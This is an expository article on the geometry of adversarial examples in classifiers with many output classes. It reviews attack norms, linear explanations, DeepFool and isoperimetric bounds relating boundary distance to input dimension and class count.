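# Geometry of adversarial examples in classifiers with very many output classes

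## What class regions are and when an adversarial input counts as near

A classifier is a program that gives every input one label from a fixed list. Most of the classifiers discussed here label images by what they show. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, has ten labels, ImageNet has 1,000, and its larger version, ImageNet-21k, has about 21,000. Neural networks label ordinary photographs well, but researchers have known since 2013 that a slight change to a photograph, often too slight for a person to notice, can make a network mislabel it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Adversarial examples are a security problem wherever somebody gains from the mistake. They are also a geometric puzzle, because they mean that a photograph of a dog lies very close, in the space of all possible images, to images that the network labels as something else. How close may depend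 on how the labels divide that space, and therefore on how many labels there are.

### Regions and boundaries

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, and an ImageNet picture at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Here D is the length of the list and K is the number of labels. Each image is a point in D-dimensional space, and if the colour values run from 0 to 1, the possible images fill a cube with sides of length 1.

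For each point, the network computes K raw scores, the logits, and outputs the label with the highest logit. A class region is the set of all inputs that get a given label. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) describes the network as partitioning the space into K such regions. Two regions meet where their logits tie for first place, and these points form the decision boundary, a surface with D − 1 dimensions.

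Class regions are easy to draw when images have only two pixels, and *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) uses such a picture to explain its method of attack. All two-pixel images form a square, with the first pixel's brightness on the horizontal axis. If a classifier outputs "cat" when the first pixel is brighter than 0.6 and "dog" otherwise, the boundary is a vertical line at 0.6. The image (0.3, 0.4) is classified as "dog" and lies 0.3 to the left of the boundary. Brightening its first pixel by slightly more than 0.3 changes the output to "cat".

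Real regions have far more complicated shapes, and the definition allows a region to be in several separate pieces. Fawzi and colleagues tested whether this happens in CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, by taking pairs of inputs with the same label and searching for a path between them that stayed inside the region. In some pairs, one input was an adversarial example or random noise altered until it got the label. They found a path for all 1,000 pairs in each of three set-ups. In that network, at least, images wrongly labelled "puma" seem to lie in the same connected piece as photographs of pumas. The regions were not convex, though. A blend of two images from one region stayed inside it about 80% of the time, but a blend of five or more usually did not.

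### Attacks and robust accuracy

An attacker adds a perturbation δ, another list of D numbers, to an input x. A norm measures the size of δ. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) defines the three norms in common use: L0 is the number of coordinates that change, L2 is the straight-line length of δ, and L∞ is the largest change to any one coordinate. The choice of norm matters a good deal because the same perturbation can have very different sizes under each. Digital images usually store each colour value in steps of 1/255. If every value in a CIFAR-10 picture moves by eight steps, the perturbation has an L∞ norm of 8/255, or about 0.03, an L2 norm of 1.74 and an L0 norm of 3,072, the largest possible.

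*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues, 2020) calls an attack untargeted if it aims for any label other than the true one, and targeted if it aims for one specific class. If an input starts with the correct label, the smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen wrong label is at least as large as the smallest one that produces a wrong label. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) therefore ranks an attack that can reach chosen targets as stronger, and a defence that stops only targeted attacks as weaker.

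Brendel and colleagues measured both distances on the same networks. For a standard ImageNet network with 1,000 classes, the median L2 perturbation was 0.13 for an untargeted attack and 0.40 for a targeted one, about three times as large. For a CIFAR-10 network with ten classes, the medians were 0.72 and 1.16, a ratio of 1.6. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes, because only the CIFAR-10 network had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated during training.

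*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no perturbation within a stated size produces a wrong label. Nobody can search every perturbation, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the network still labels correctly. The measured value is an upper bound, which a better attack may lower. Ordinary training gives almost no protection. One such network that Salvatore and colleagues tested labelled 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%.

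The best results on RobustBench, the standard public ranking, are much higher. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives these figures for the most robust model on each dataset:

| Dataset | K | D | L∞ limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

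Rankings of this kind cannot isolate the effect of K, because the datasets differ in more than their number of classes. The first two rows use the same image size and the same limit, and CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10. But CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10, and its accuracy is 18 points lower even without an attack. ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100 and a higher robust accuracy, but its L∞ limit is less than half as large and its images are far larger.

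### How near is near

Whether a perturbation of 1.74 is small can be judged against the length of a typical input or the distance between two inputs. A random image, with each colour value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, has an average squared length of D/3, so its length is about 32 for CIFAR-10 and 224 for ImageNet. The average squared distance between two such images is D/6, as Salvatore and colleagues note, so they are about 22.6 apart for CIFAR-10 and 158 for ImageNet. Changing every colour value by 8/255 moves an image about 8% of that distance. The perturbation of 0.13 that sufficed against the ImageNet network is less than a thousandth of the ImageNet distance.

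Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, also judge nearness by the average distance between random images. This measure is weak because random images look like television static, which nobody needs to classify. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) instead uses the average distance from a training image to the nearest training image of the opposite class.

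However, most people take a small perturbation to mean one that a person would miss. Dai and Gifford remark that imperceptibility is hard to define formally, which is why researchers use the norm as a proxy. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested how well the L∞ norm serves this purpose. They showed 330 people photographs of birds and asked which ones had been perturbed. Participants mostly missed changes of 1/255, caught a majority at 4/255 and caught over 80% at 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10. They knew what to look for and had seen examples, and the photographs were larger than CIFAR-10 pictures, so the result may overstate what a casual viewer would notice. Noticing a perturbation also doesn't mean misidentifying the bird. Still, "imperceptible" is too strong a word for 8/255. *RAID* (2025),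 a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, does not use the word for its own perturbations, which start at 8/255.

A network can also resist small perturbations without drawing its boundaries where people would. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the ranking, calls such resistance necessary but not sufficient. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made to set it against another network, which is no better than chance. The majority view of the other participants matched people's choices at least 85% of the time. The images were chosen to be hard for the networks, so these rates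 are a poor guide to performance on everyday photographs. But they show that a network can keep its label stable around ordinary images and still have a class region with the wrong shape further out.

### Language models as classifiers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes one logit for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. Always picking the token with the highest logit makes the model a classifier with K = V classes. The openly available Pythia language models have V = 50,304.

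Appending the chosen token and running the model again produces a second token, and t rounds produce one of V^t possible texts of t tokens. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) treats each text as a class, so an experimenter can increase the number of classes by increasing t, without changing the model. Some classes may have empty regions because no input produces their texts.

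Tokens are discrete, so a token can't be changed slightly the way a shade of grey can. Fort therefore perturbs activations, the vectors of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. In the Pythia models Fort tested, each vector has between 512 and 2,560 numbers. Regions, boundaries and distances have the same meaning in this space as they do for images.

Class counts this large are easier to compare as logarithms. A classifier with K classes has log₂ K output bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out one class. For a text of t tokens from a vocabulary of size V, the number of output bits is t × log₂ V.

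| Classifier | Number of classes | Output bits |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet-21k | about 21,000 | 14.4 |
| Pythia, one token | 50,304 | 15.6 |
| Pythia, 100 tokens | about 10^470 | 1,562 |

Going from ten classes to 21,000 adds only 11 bits to the output, while the input has 150,528 dimensions. A hundred tokens of text, however, contain more bits than a small model's activation vector has dimensions. Fort expects that when outputs exceed inputs in this way, adversarial examples will no longer routinely be nearby.

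### Splitting a class into finer ones

Dividing a classifier's "dog" region among breeds increases the number of classes without moving any existing boundary.

For untargeted attacks, splitting classes more finely either shrinks the distance to the nearest other label or leaves it the same. Each fine class, such as a dog breed, lies wholly inside one coarse class, such as "dog", so any perturbation that changes the coarse label also changes the fine label. The finer classifier adds perturbations that change only the fine label, such as those that turn a beagle into a husky, and the smallest successful perturbation may be one of these.

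Splitting "dog" into breeds has the opposite effect when an attacker starts from a cat and wants one chosen label. Every input labelled "husky" was previously labelled "dog", so the nearest "husky" input is at least as far from the cat as the nearest "dog" input was.

The two-pixel classifier shows both effects. If we split its dog region so that images with a second pixel below 0.5 are beagles and the rest are huskies, the dog at (0.3, 0.4) becomes a beagle. We also consider a cat at (0.9, 0.2).

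| Attack | L2 before and after | L∞ before and after | L0 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog image to any other label | 0.3, then 0.1 | 0.3, then 0.1 | 1, then 1 |
| Cat image to "dog", then to "husky" | 0.3, then 0.42 | 0.3, then 0.3 | 1, then 2 |
| Cat image to "dog", then to "beagle" | 0.3, then 0.3 | 0.3, then 0.3 | 1, then 1 |

The pattern in the last row holds in general: splitting a class can move some targets farther away, but never all of them. The dog region is the union of its breeds' regions, so the dog-labelled input nearest to the cat belongs to some breed, and that breed is exactly as near as "dog" was before the split.

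The proof works for any norm, any D and regions of any shape, but it requires each new class to lie inside a single old one. A new class that covers parts of both the dog and cat regions can remove part of the old boundary between them, and an input near that part may end up further from any other label than it was before.

More classes therefore cannot help against an attacker who will accept any error, though they also cannot make it easier for an attacker to get a particular fine label.

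ImageNet is close to a real case of the dog example, since 130 of its 1,000 classes are canines. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) notes that untargeted attacks on it can produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as one breed of sled dog for another, and instead targets the class that the network rates least likely. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) counted how often such misclassifications happen. They collected 289,244 cases in which an adversarial image made on one network also fooled another. Of the images that began as canines, 84.6% were labelled as another canine. If the errors had spread evenly over the other 999 classes, the share would have been 13%. If all canines had shared one label, most of these attacks on canine images would not have counted as successes, although an attacker would presumably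 have searched further for an error outside the canines.

All of this assumes that the old boundaries stay fixed. In practice, engineers who want finer labels train a new network, which moves the boundaries. Qian and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with two to ten labels, keeping one class intact and varying the number of labels by merging other classes. They counted only confusions between the intact class and the rest, so adding boundaries among the rest would not have changed the score if the old boundaries had stayed fixed. Robust accuracy still fell as the number of labels rose, mostly between two and six labels.

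*Feature Averaging* (2024) reports the opposite. It compares, on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a network trained with two labels to one trained with ten, whose logits the researchers then combined into two groups of five. The ten-label network withstood L∞ attacks better. The two studies group the classes differently, one against nine in the first and five against five in the second, and Qian and colleagues used adversarial training throughout. Either choice might matter, but the splitting argument can't be used to determine which, because it doesn't predict where a newly trained network will put its boundaries.

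## 2013 to 2017: distances to class boundaries in linear classifiers

The splitting argument compares distances but doesn't estimate their size. Estimating a distance requires either an attack on a real network or a formula for its scores, and researchers developed both between 2013 and 2017. The formula assumes that every score is a linear function of the input. This isn't true of neural networks, but the linear case shows how the distance depends on D and K.

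### The first measurements

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In their targeted attack, they chose a wrong label for each image and looked for the smallest perturbation, in L2 norm, that made the network predict that label while keeping every colour value between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's error in predicting the chosen label.

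The search succeeded on every image tested. For AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065. This is the root-mean-square change per colour value, equal to less than two of the 255 steps in a digital image.

They also attacked classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST, a dataset with ten classes and 784 pixels per image. Reducing accuracy to zero took average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers, and 0.062 for a linear classifier working directly on the pixels, so depth was not the cause of the vulnerability. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times the adversarial distortion, still left 51% of the digits correctly classified.

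Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs might resemble the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number but are so rare that a random draw from the real numbers has zero probability of hitting one. One of their experiments counts against this idea, because two separately trained networks would be unlikely to share such rare inputs. They trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, made perturbations for the first and enlarged them to a distortion of 0.1. These fooled the second network 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

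### Many small changes in one direction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause of adversarial examples. A linear score is a weighted sum of the D colour values. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε raises the score most by adding ε to the values with positive weights and subtracting ε from those with negative weights. Every product of weight and value then increases, and the score rises by ε × m × D, where m is the average absolute weight.

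Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 0.01. Changing one colour value by ε moves the score by 0.0001. If every change has the same sign as its weight, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture raises the score by 0.31, and changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture raises it by 15. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the ImageNet score typically moves by about 0.04.

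Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be fooled by many small changes to the input, as linear classifiers are. Their fast gradient sign method uses the gradient to find which direction of change in each input value increases the network's loss, then moves every value by ε in that direction. On MNIST, this single step with ε = 0.25 produced error rates of 99.9% for a linear classifier and 89.4% for a neural network. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional network had an error rate of 87.15%.

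The linear account also explains why one perturbation can fool several networks. A perturbation only has to overlap enough with a network's harmful direction, and networks trained for the same task tend to have similar harmful directions because they learn similar weights.

### The nearest of K − 1 boundaries

With more than two classes, the attacker has a choice of boundaries. Let class i have the score s_i = w_i · x + b_i, where w_i is its list of D weights and b_i is a constant. If x has label i, a perturbation δ changes the lead of class i over class j by (w_i − w_j) · δ. For a given L2 length, the lead shrinks fastest when δ points along w_j − w_i, and it then shrinks by |w_i − w_j| for each unit of length. The lead therefore reaches zero at a distance of

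(s_i − s_j) / |w_i − w_j|.

A point in class i has a distance to the boundary with each of the other K − 1 classes, and the shortest of these is its distance to the decision boundary. The region of class i is the set of points on class i's side of all K − 1 boundaries, so it is a convex polyhedron, without holes or separate pieces.

The nearest boundary can belong to a class other than the one with the second-highest score. Suppose class 1 leads class 2 by 1 point and class 3 by 3 points, and the corresponding weight differences have lengths 1 and 4. The distances to the boundaries are then 1/1 = 1 and 3/4 = 0.75, so the boundary with class 3 is nearer. *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures* (2018) uses the same weight differences to analyse robustness, and its theorem links having more classes to a classifier being easier to fool.

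*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turned the formula into an attack on neural networks. The attack replaces each class score with its linear approximation at the current point, using the gradient in place of the weights. It then computes the K − 1 distances, steps to the nearest boundary and repeats until the label changes. For L∞ attacks, the formula divides by the sum of the absolute weight differences instead of the Euclidean length of the weight difference. Goodfellow and colleagues exploited the same sum.

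The table gives the average L2 length of DeepFool's perturbations as a share of the image's own length, for two networks per dataset.

| Dataset | K | D | Perturbation relative to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 784 | 11% and 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3,072 | 2.3% and 3.0% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 150,528 | 0.19% and 0.27% |

The ImageNet networks have the nearest boundaries, but the number of classes can't be the only reason. The distances for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks differ by a factor of more than three, although both datasets have ten classes. The measured distances are upper bounds because DeepFool does not always find the shortest perturbation.

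### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that a larger D increases both the original score and the attacker's effect on it. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied D by 51, and trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s at each size. At both sizes, an attacker had to change each pixel by about 0.16 to fool the classifier on 99% of the digits. Dube (2018), in *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*, raised the same objection.

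The objection is right for enlarged digits, but not for every image. Enlarging a digit repeats information that was already there, so its score and the attacker's effect both grow in proportion to D, as they do for any image that matches the weights throughout. If most of the products in an image's score cancel, the score grows only with √D, while the attacker's effect still grows in proportion to D.

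Real photographs contain new detail at higher resolution. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same photographs to sizes between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels and trained separate networks at each size. Attacks generally needed smaller changes per pixel as the size increased. For one network that classified seeds, the root-mean-square change that was enough for the attack to succeed on 90% of the images fell from 0.0054 to 0.0026. The experiment does not show whether the cause is the geometry of the images or the design of the networks.

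A linear classifier with a large input dimension D does not necessarily have adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin trained one on 100 × 100 images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was entirely black or entirely white. It learned to ignore the noise, so an attacker could reach its boundary only by turning the right half grey, which anyone would notice.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* shows that if the average images of two classes are close together, any accurate linear classifier must have a boundary close to typical inputs. This is because the average distances of the two classes from the boundary, with misclassified images counted as negative, can't add up to more than the distance between the two average images. In the black-and-white example that distance is very large, so this limit doesn't force the boundary to be close to typical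 inputs.

A boundary can also be much closer to the inputs than it needs to be. Suppose that all inputs of one class lie near (1, 0) and those of the other near (−1, 0). A classifier that uses the sign of the first coordinate has its boundary at a distance of 1 from both points. Adding ten times the second coordinate to the score doesn't change how these inputs are classified, because that coordinate is always about zero. But the weight vector's length rises from 1 to about 10, and the distance falls to about 0.1. Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting, and found that stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced it in linear classifiers.

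Real networks are also less linear than the argument assumes. Salvatore and colleagues note that the argument does not easily explain why attacks with many small steps work better than single-step attacks. On the two ImageNet networks, DeepFool's perturbations were 13 and 25 times shorter than those of the single-step fast gradient sign method. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of repeated steps, because the single-step method used one ε for all images, chosen so that 90% of them were misclassified.

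Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) acknowledge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They attribute much of the problem to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

### Why random noise is so much weaker

If the boundary is flat, an image can be extremely close to a mistake and still withstand a good deal of noise, because only the part of a perturbation that points straight towards the boundary brings the image closer to it. A random direction in D dimensions is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, so typically only about 1/√D of a random step goes towards the boundary. Random noise must therefore be roughly √D times as long as the best perturbation to cross the boundary. For an ImageNet picture, √D is 388.

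*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved a result for linear classifiers about attackers who control only some of the D input dimensions. If an attacker can choose the best perturbation within m randomly selected directions, it must be about √(D/m) times as long as the smallest perturbation that works when all directions are available. An attacker who controls 1% of the directions therefore needs a perturbation about 10 times the minimum length. On four networks with ten or 1,000 classes, the measured lengths were within 10% of this prediction on average, for values of m down to a hundredth of D.

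The number of classes has only a weak effect on the result. Random noise might cross any of the K − 1 boundaries, so the proof adds up the probabilities of crossing each one. The theorem holds with a probability above 1 − 2(K + 1)δ, where a smaller δ gives looser bounds. With D at 150,528 and a required probability of 95%, random noise must be at least 91 times as long as the best perturbation to cross a boundary for ten classes, and 72 times for 1,000 classes. Multiplying the number of classes by 100 therefore lowers the guarantee by about a fifth.

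For neural networks, the proof also requires the boundary between each relevant pair of classes to be nearly flat over the distances involved. The condition allows sharp corners where several regions meet, which linear classifiers also have. In two-dimensional slices, the boundaries of three networks looked nearly flat except at such corners.

### Flat boundaries and connected regions

A more detailed study by Fawzi and colleagues in 2017 measured curvature in every direction at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 images, for two CIFAR-10 networks. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few, and many of the curved directions were the same from image to image. On average, 60% to 64% of the length of an adversarial perturbation lay within a set of 200 of these shared directions, compared with 25% for random noise and about 10% for the difference between two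 images. Noise confined to these directions also caused many more errors than noise outside them.

The network's nearest boundary is flat in most directions but curves in a few, unlike a linear classifier's boundary, which is flat in all of them. The network is especially sensitive in the curved directions, and an attacker can use similar directions on many images.

The same study found the connected but non-convex regions described earlier, though theory guarantees connectedness only for some networks. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves that decision regions are connected when no hidden layer is wider than the input and the network's internal functions meet certain conditions. Common image networks have much wider layers, so the theorem does not apply to them.

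A connected region could still have a hole through it, like a ring. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for such holes in the decision regions of six ImageNet networks. They joined four images with the same label into a closed loop inside the region and tried to span the loop with a surface that also stayed inside. Wherever the surface left the region, they divided the surface into smaller patches and moved the stray points back. They filled all 6,000 loops, at a resolution of half a brightness step per pixel.

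On an artificial region with a known hole, the method correctly failed to fill a loop around the hole unless the hole was smaller than the resolution. It checks only sampled points on the surfaces, though, and 6,000 loops are few in a space with 150,528 dimensions. Even so, the results are some evidence against the idea of scattered pockets. An image can lie very close to another class even when both class regions are large and connected, because the boundary between them can pass near the image.

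### An illustration with random scores

A hypothetical untrained classifier shows how D and K together determine the distances. Suppose that its K weight vectors have length 1 and point in random directions, that its scores have no bias terms, that the input has length √D, and that ln K is much smaller than D. The input gets the label with the highest score.

Each score then behaves like an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For large K, the highest of K draws is about √(2 ln K), and its average lead over the second-highest is about 1/√(2 ln K). Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the weight vectors are about √2 apart. Dividing the lead by √2 gives a distance of 1/(2√(ln K)) to the nearest boundary. As a share of the input's length, this is

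1 / (2√(D ln K)).

A typical chosen class has a score near 0, so it trails the leader by √(2 ln K). Overtaking the leader alone would take a distance of √(ln K), because the attacker could lower one score while raising the other. But the chosen class must beat every other class, and many of them score only slightly less than the leader. The attacker has to do most of the work by raising the chosen score, which takes a distance of about √(2 ln K). As a share of the input's length, this is

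√(2 ln K / D).

The table applies both formulas to inputs with 150,528 dimensions.

| K | Nearest boundary | Typical chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.96% |
| 21,000 | 0.04% | 1.15% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 1.35% |

More classes bring the nearest boundary closer and move a typical chosen class farther away, but both effects are small because they depend on the number of classes, K, only through its logarithm. Squaring K has the same effect on the nearest boundary as doubling the number of dimensions. The formulas are approximations for large K. At K = 1,000, they give 0.96% for the best targeted perturbation, while a numerical calculation gives about 0.7%.

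Several of the assumptions do not hold for trained networks. Training increases the lead of the correct class, which moves the nearest boundary farther away. Similar classes share features, so their weight vectors are not perpendicular. In a network, gradients replace those vectors, and they differ in length and change from point to point. The colour values of neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated.

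In the illustration with 1,000 classes, a typical chosen class is 14 to 20 times as far away as the nearest boundary. In the ImageNet network that Brendel and colleagues attacked, targeted perturbations were only about three times as long as untargeted ones. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that targeting a chosen class was only modestly harder, and that the difference shrank as the resolution increased. A plausible reason for these smaller gaps is that the sensitive directions found in 2017 affect many scores at once, whereas in the illustration each class has its own, nearly separate direction.

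The dependence on D is more robust, at least for random weights. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that, in such networks, one step of about 1/√D of the input's length is enough to change the sign of the output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies the same question for convolutional networks. The dependence was weaker in the trained seed classifier, where the necessary change per pixel halved as D grew 39-fold. A 1/√D rule would have cut it to about a sixth. The dependence on K also rests on the assumption of random scores. The 2018 proofs that more classes bring the nearest boundary closer rely instead on assumptions about how the inputs are distributed.

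## 2018: proofs that more classes bring the nearest boundary closer

A classifier's boundaries can have any shape, so a limit that holds for every classifier has to come from properties of the inputs. In 2018, several groups derived such limits from isoperimetric inequalities, theorems about how quickly a set grows as its edge moves outwards.

### The isoperimetric inequality

By the classical isoperimetric inequality, a ball has the smallest surface area of all solids with a given volume. It therefore also gains the least volume when we expand each solid to include every point within a fixed distance of it.

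The version used in 2018 replaces volume with the probability that a set contains a random point in n-dimensional space. The point's coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among sets with the same probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when expanded to include all points within a distance u. If Φ(a) is the probability that a single standard normal number is below a, then a set with probability Φ(a) expands to one with probability at least Φ(a + u).

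This formula does not depend on the number of dimensions. A set with probability 1/2 has a = 0, so at least Φ(2), or 97.7%, of the probability lies within a distance of 2 of it. A typical point is about 10 from the origin in 100 dimensions and about 100 from it in 10,000 dimensions. A distance of 2 is small by comparison, so almost all of the probability is close to the set relative to the size of the space.

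### From one class to all the others

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, applied this inequality to images from a generative model. The model draws a latent vector, a list of n standard normal numbers, and a function g turns it into an image. The proof assumes that g is smooth, meaning that if two latent vectors are a distance u apart, their images are at most ω(u) apart, where ω is a fixed increasing function. For example, if g never stretches a distance by more than a factor of L, then ω(u) is L × u.

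The proof has five steps.

1. Give each latent vector the label of its image. The K class regions then divide the latent space as well.
2. Pick a class i with probability p_i. All the other classes together form a set with probability 1 − p_i. Write this as Φ(a_i).
3. Expand that set by a distance u. Its probability is now at least Φ(a_i + u). Everything it gained belongs to class i and lies within u of another class, so these points have a probability of at least Φ(a_i + u) − Φ(a_i).
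4. Add up this quantity over all K classes. The regions don't overlap, so no point counts twice.
5. Return to images. A latent step of length u changes the image by at most ω(u), so the sum is a lower limit on the share of images that have a differently labelled image within ω(u).

The proof uses nothing about the classifier except the probabilities of its classes. With two equally probable classes, the set in step 2 has probability 50%. With 1,000 equally probable classes, it has probability 99.9%, and each class has a region so small that few of its points can be far from the edge.

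The altered image in this proof is an output of the generator. An attacker who can change the pixels in any way may find a closer adversarial image. But Fawzi and colleagues show that if a classifier gives every image the label of the nearest image the generator can produce, an unrestricted attack must move the image at least half as far as an attack that stays within the generator's outputs.

The same method shows that two classifiers share adversarial perturbations. If they disagree on a fraction δ of the images and no class is too large, the guaranteed fraction of images for which one perturbation crosses a boundary of both classifiers is only 2δ lower than for a single classifier. Two accurate classifiers rarely disagree, so this may be one reason why perturbations made for one network fool another.

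### How much the number of classes matters

For K equally likely classes, let a = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/K), and let φ be the density of the normal distribution. The formula of Fawzi and colleagues then limits the mean latent distance to the nearest other class to

K φ(a) − a.

They also give a simpler expression, ln(4π ln K) / √(2 ln K), for five or more classes. The table lists the values of both expressions. The percentages are for 100 latent dimensions, where a typical latent vector has length 10.

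| K | Limit on mean latent distance | Share of latent length | Simpler expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 8.0% | not valid |
| 10 | 0.47 | 4.7% | 1.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 2.8% | 1.20 |
| 21,000 | 0.23 | 2.3% | 1.08 |
| 50,000 | 0.22 | 2.2% | 1.06 |

The simpler expression is three to five times too large, so it understates how close the boundary must be. Both columns fall slowly as K grows. Going from two classes to ten lowers the limit by 41%, while going from 1,000 to 50,000 lowers it by only 20%. Halving the limit for 1,000 classes would take about 500 billion classes. For very large K, the limit approaches 1/√(2 ln K), which is √2 times the distance in the linear classifier with random scores. Both therefore depend on K in the same way, although the limit applies to any classifier.

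A second formula in the paper gives the share of images near a boundary. At least

1 − √(π/2) × exp(−u²/2) × exp(−u √(ln(K² / (4π ln K))))

of the images have another class within a latent distance u. At u = 2, the guarantee is 83% without the last factor, and 99.96% with it for 1,000 classes. The paper's main text prints the image distance η in the last exponent, but the derivation in its appendix requires the latent distance, u = ω⁻¹(η).

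With two classes, a flat boundary through the centre of the latent space reaches the limit exactly. With three or more, no classifier can reach it, because every class region would have to be a half-space and at most two half-spaces fit into a space without overlapping. Scattered regions do much worse than the limit. In a checkerboard of two classes in 100 latent dimensions, with squares of side 1, at least 87% of points lie within 0.02 of the other class, compared with 1.6% for a flat boundary.

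The figures also depend on the classes being equally likely. If one of 1,000 classes covers 90% of the images and the other 999 share the rest, the limit on the mean distance is 1.35, higher than for two equal classes. Adding labels brings the boundary closer only if it splits the large classes into smaller ones.

### Real networks and the limit

Fawzi and colleagues compared the limit with real networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), which each have ten classes. For each dataset, they trained a generator with 100 latent dimensions and attacked several networks on the generated images. The table gives the distance within which the label changes for a quarter of the images, as a fraction of the typical length of a latent vector or an image.

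| Dataset | Distance measured | Theoretical limit | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Latent | 1.6% | 0.61% to 0.66% |
| SVHN | Image, staying within the generator's outputs | 36% | 3.1% to 3.3% |
| SVHN | Image, any change | 36% | 0.39% to 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent | 1.6% | 0.25% to 0.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Image, staying within the generator's outputs | 10% | 0.48% to 0.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Image, any change | 10% | 0.02% to 0.20% |

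In latent space, the SVHN networks reach about 40% of the limit. In image space, unrestricted attacks on CIFAR-10 succeed at only a fiftieth of the limit for an adversarially trained network, and at about a five-hundredth for one of the ordinary networks. Part of this gap comes from the proof, which converts latent distances into image distances using an estimate of the most the generator can stretch them. Most latent steps are stretched less. The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks' figures are also about a hundred times smaller than the DeepFool averages for real CIFAR-10 photographs, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Even a large correction would leave these networks well below the limit. Going from ten classes to 1,000 lowers the limit by less than half, which is small compared with the gap.

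The isoperimetric inequality predicts distances better for noisy photographs. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues needed no generator because they added normally distributed noise to one photograph at a time in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23, while the noise moves a CIFAR-10 picture by about 5.5. The distances for five networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet were close to this bound. The bound doesn't depend directly on the number of classes K, so extra classes could affect it only by raising the error rate under noise.

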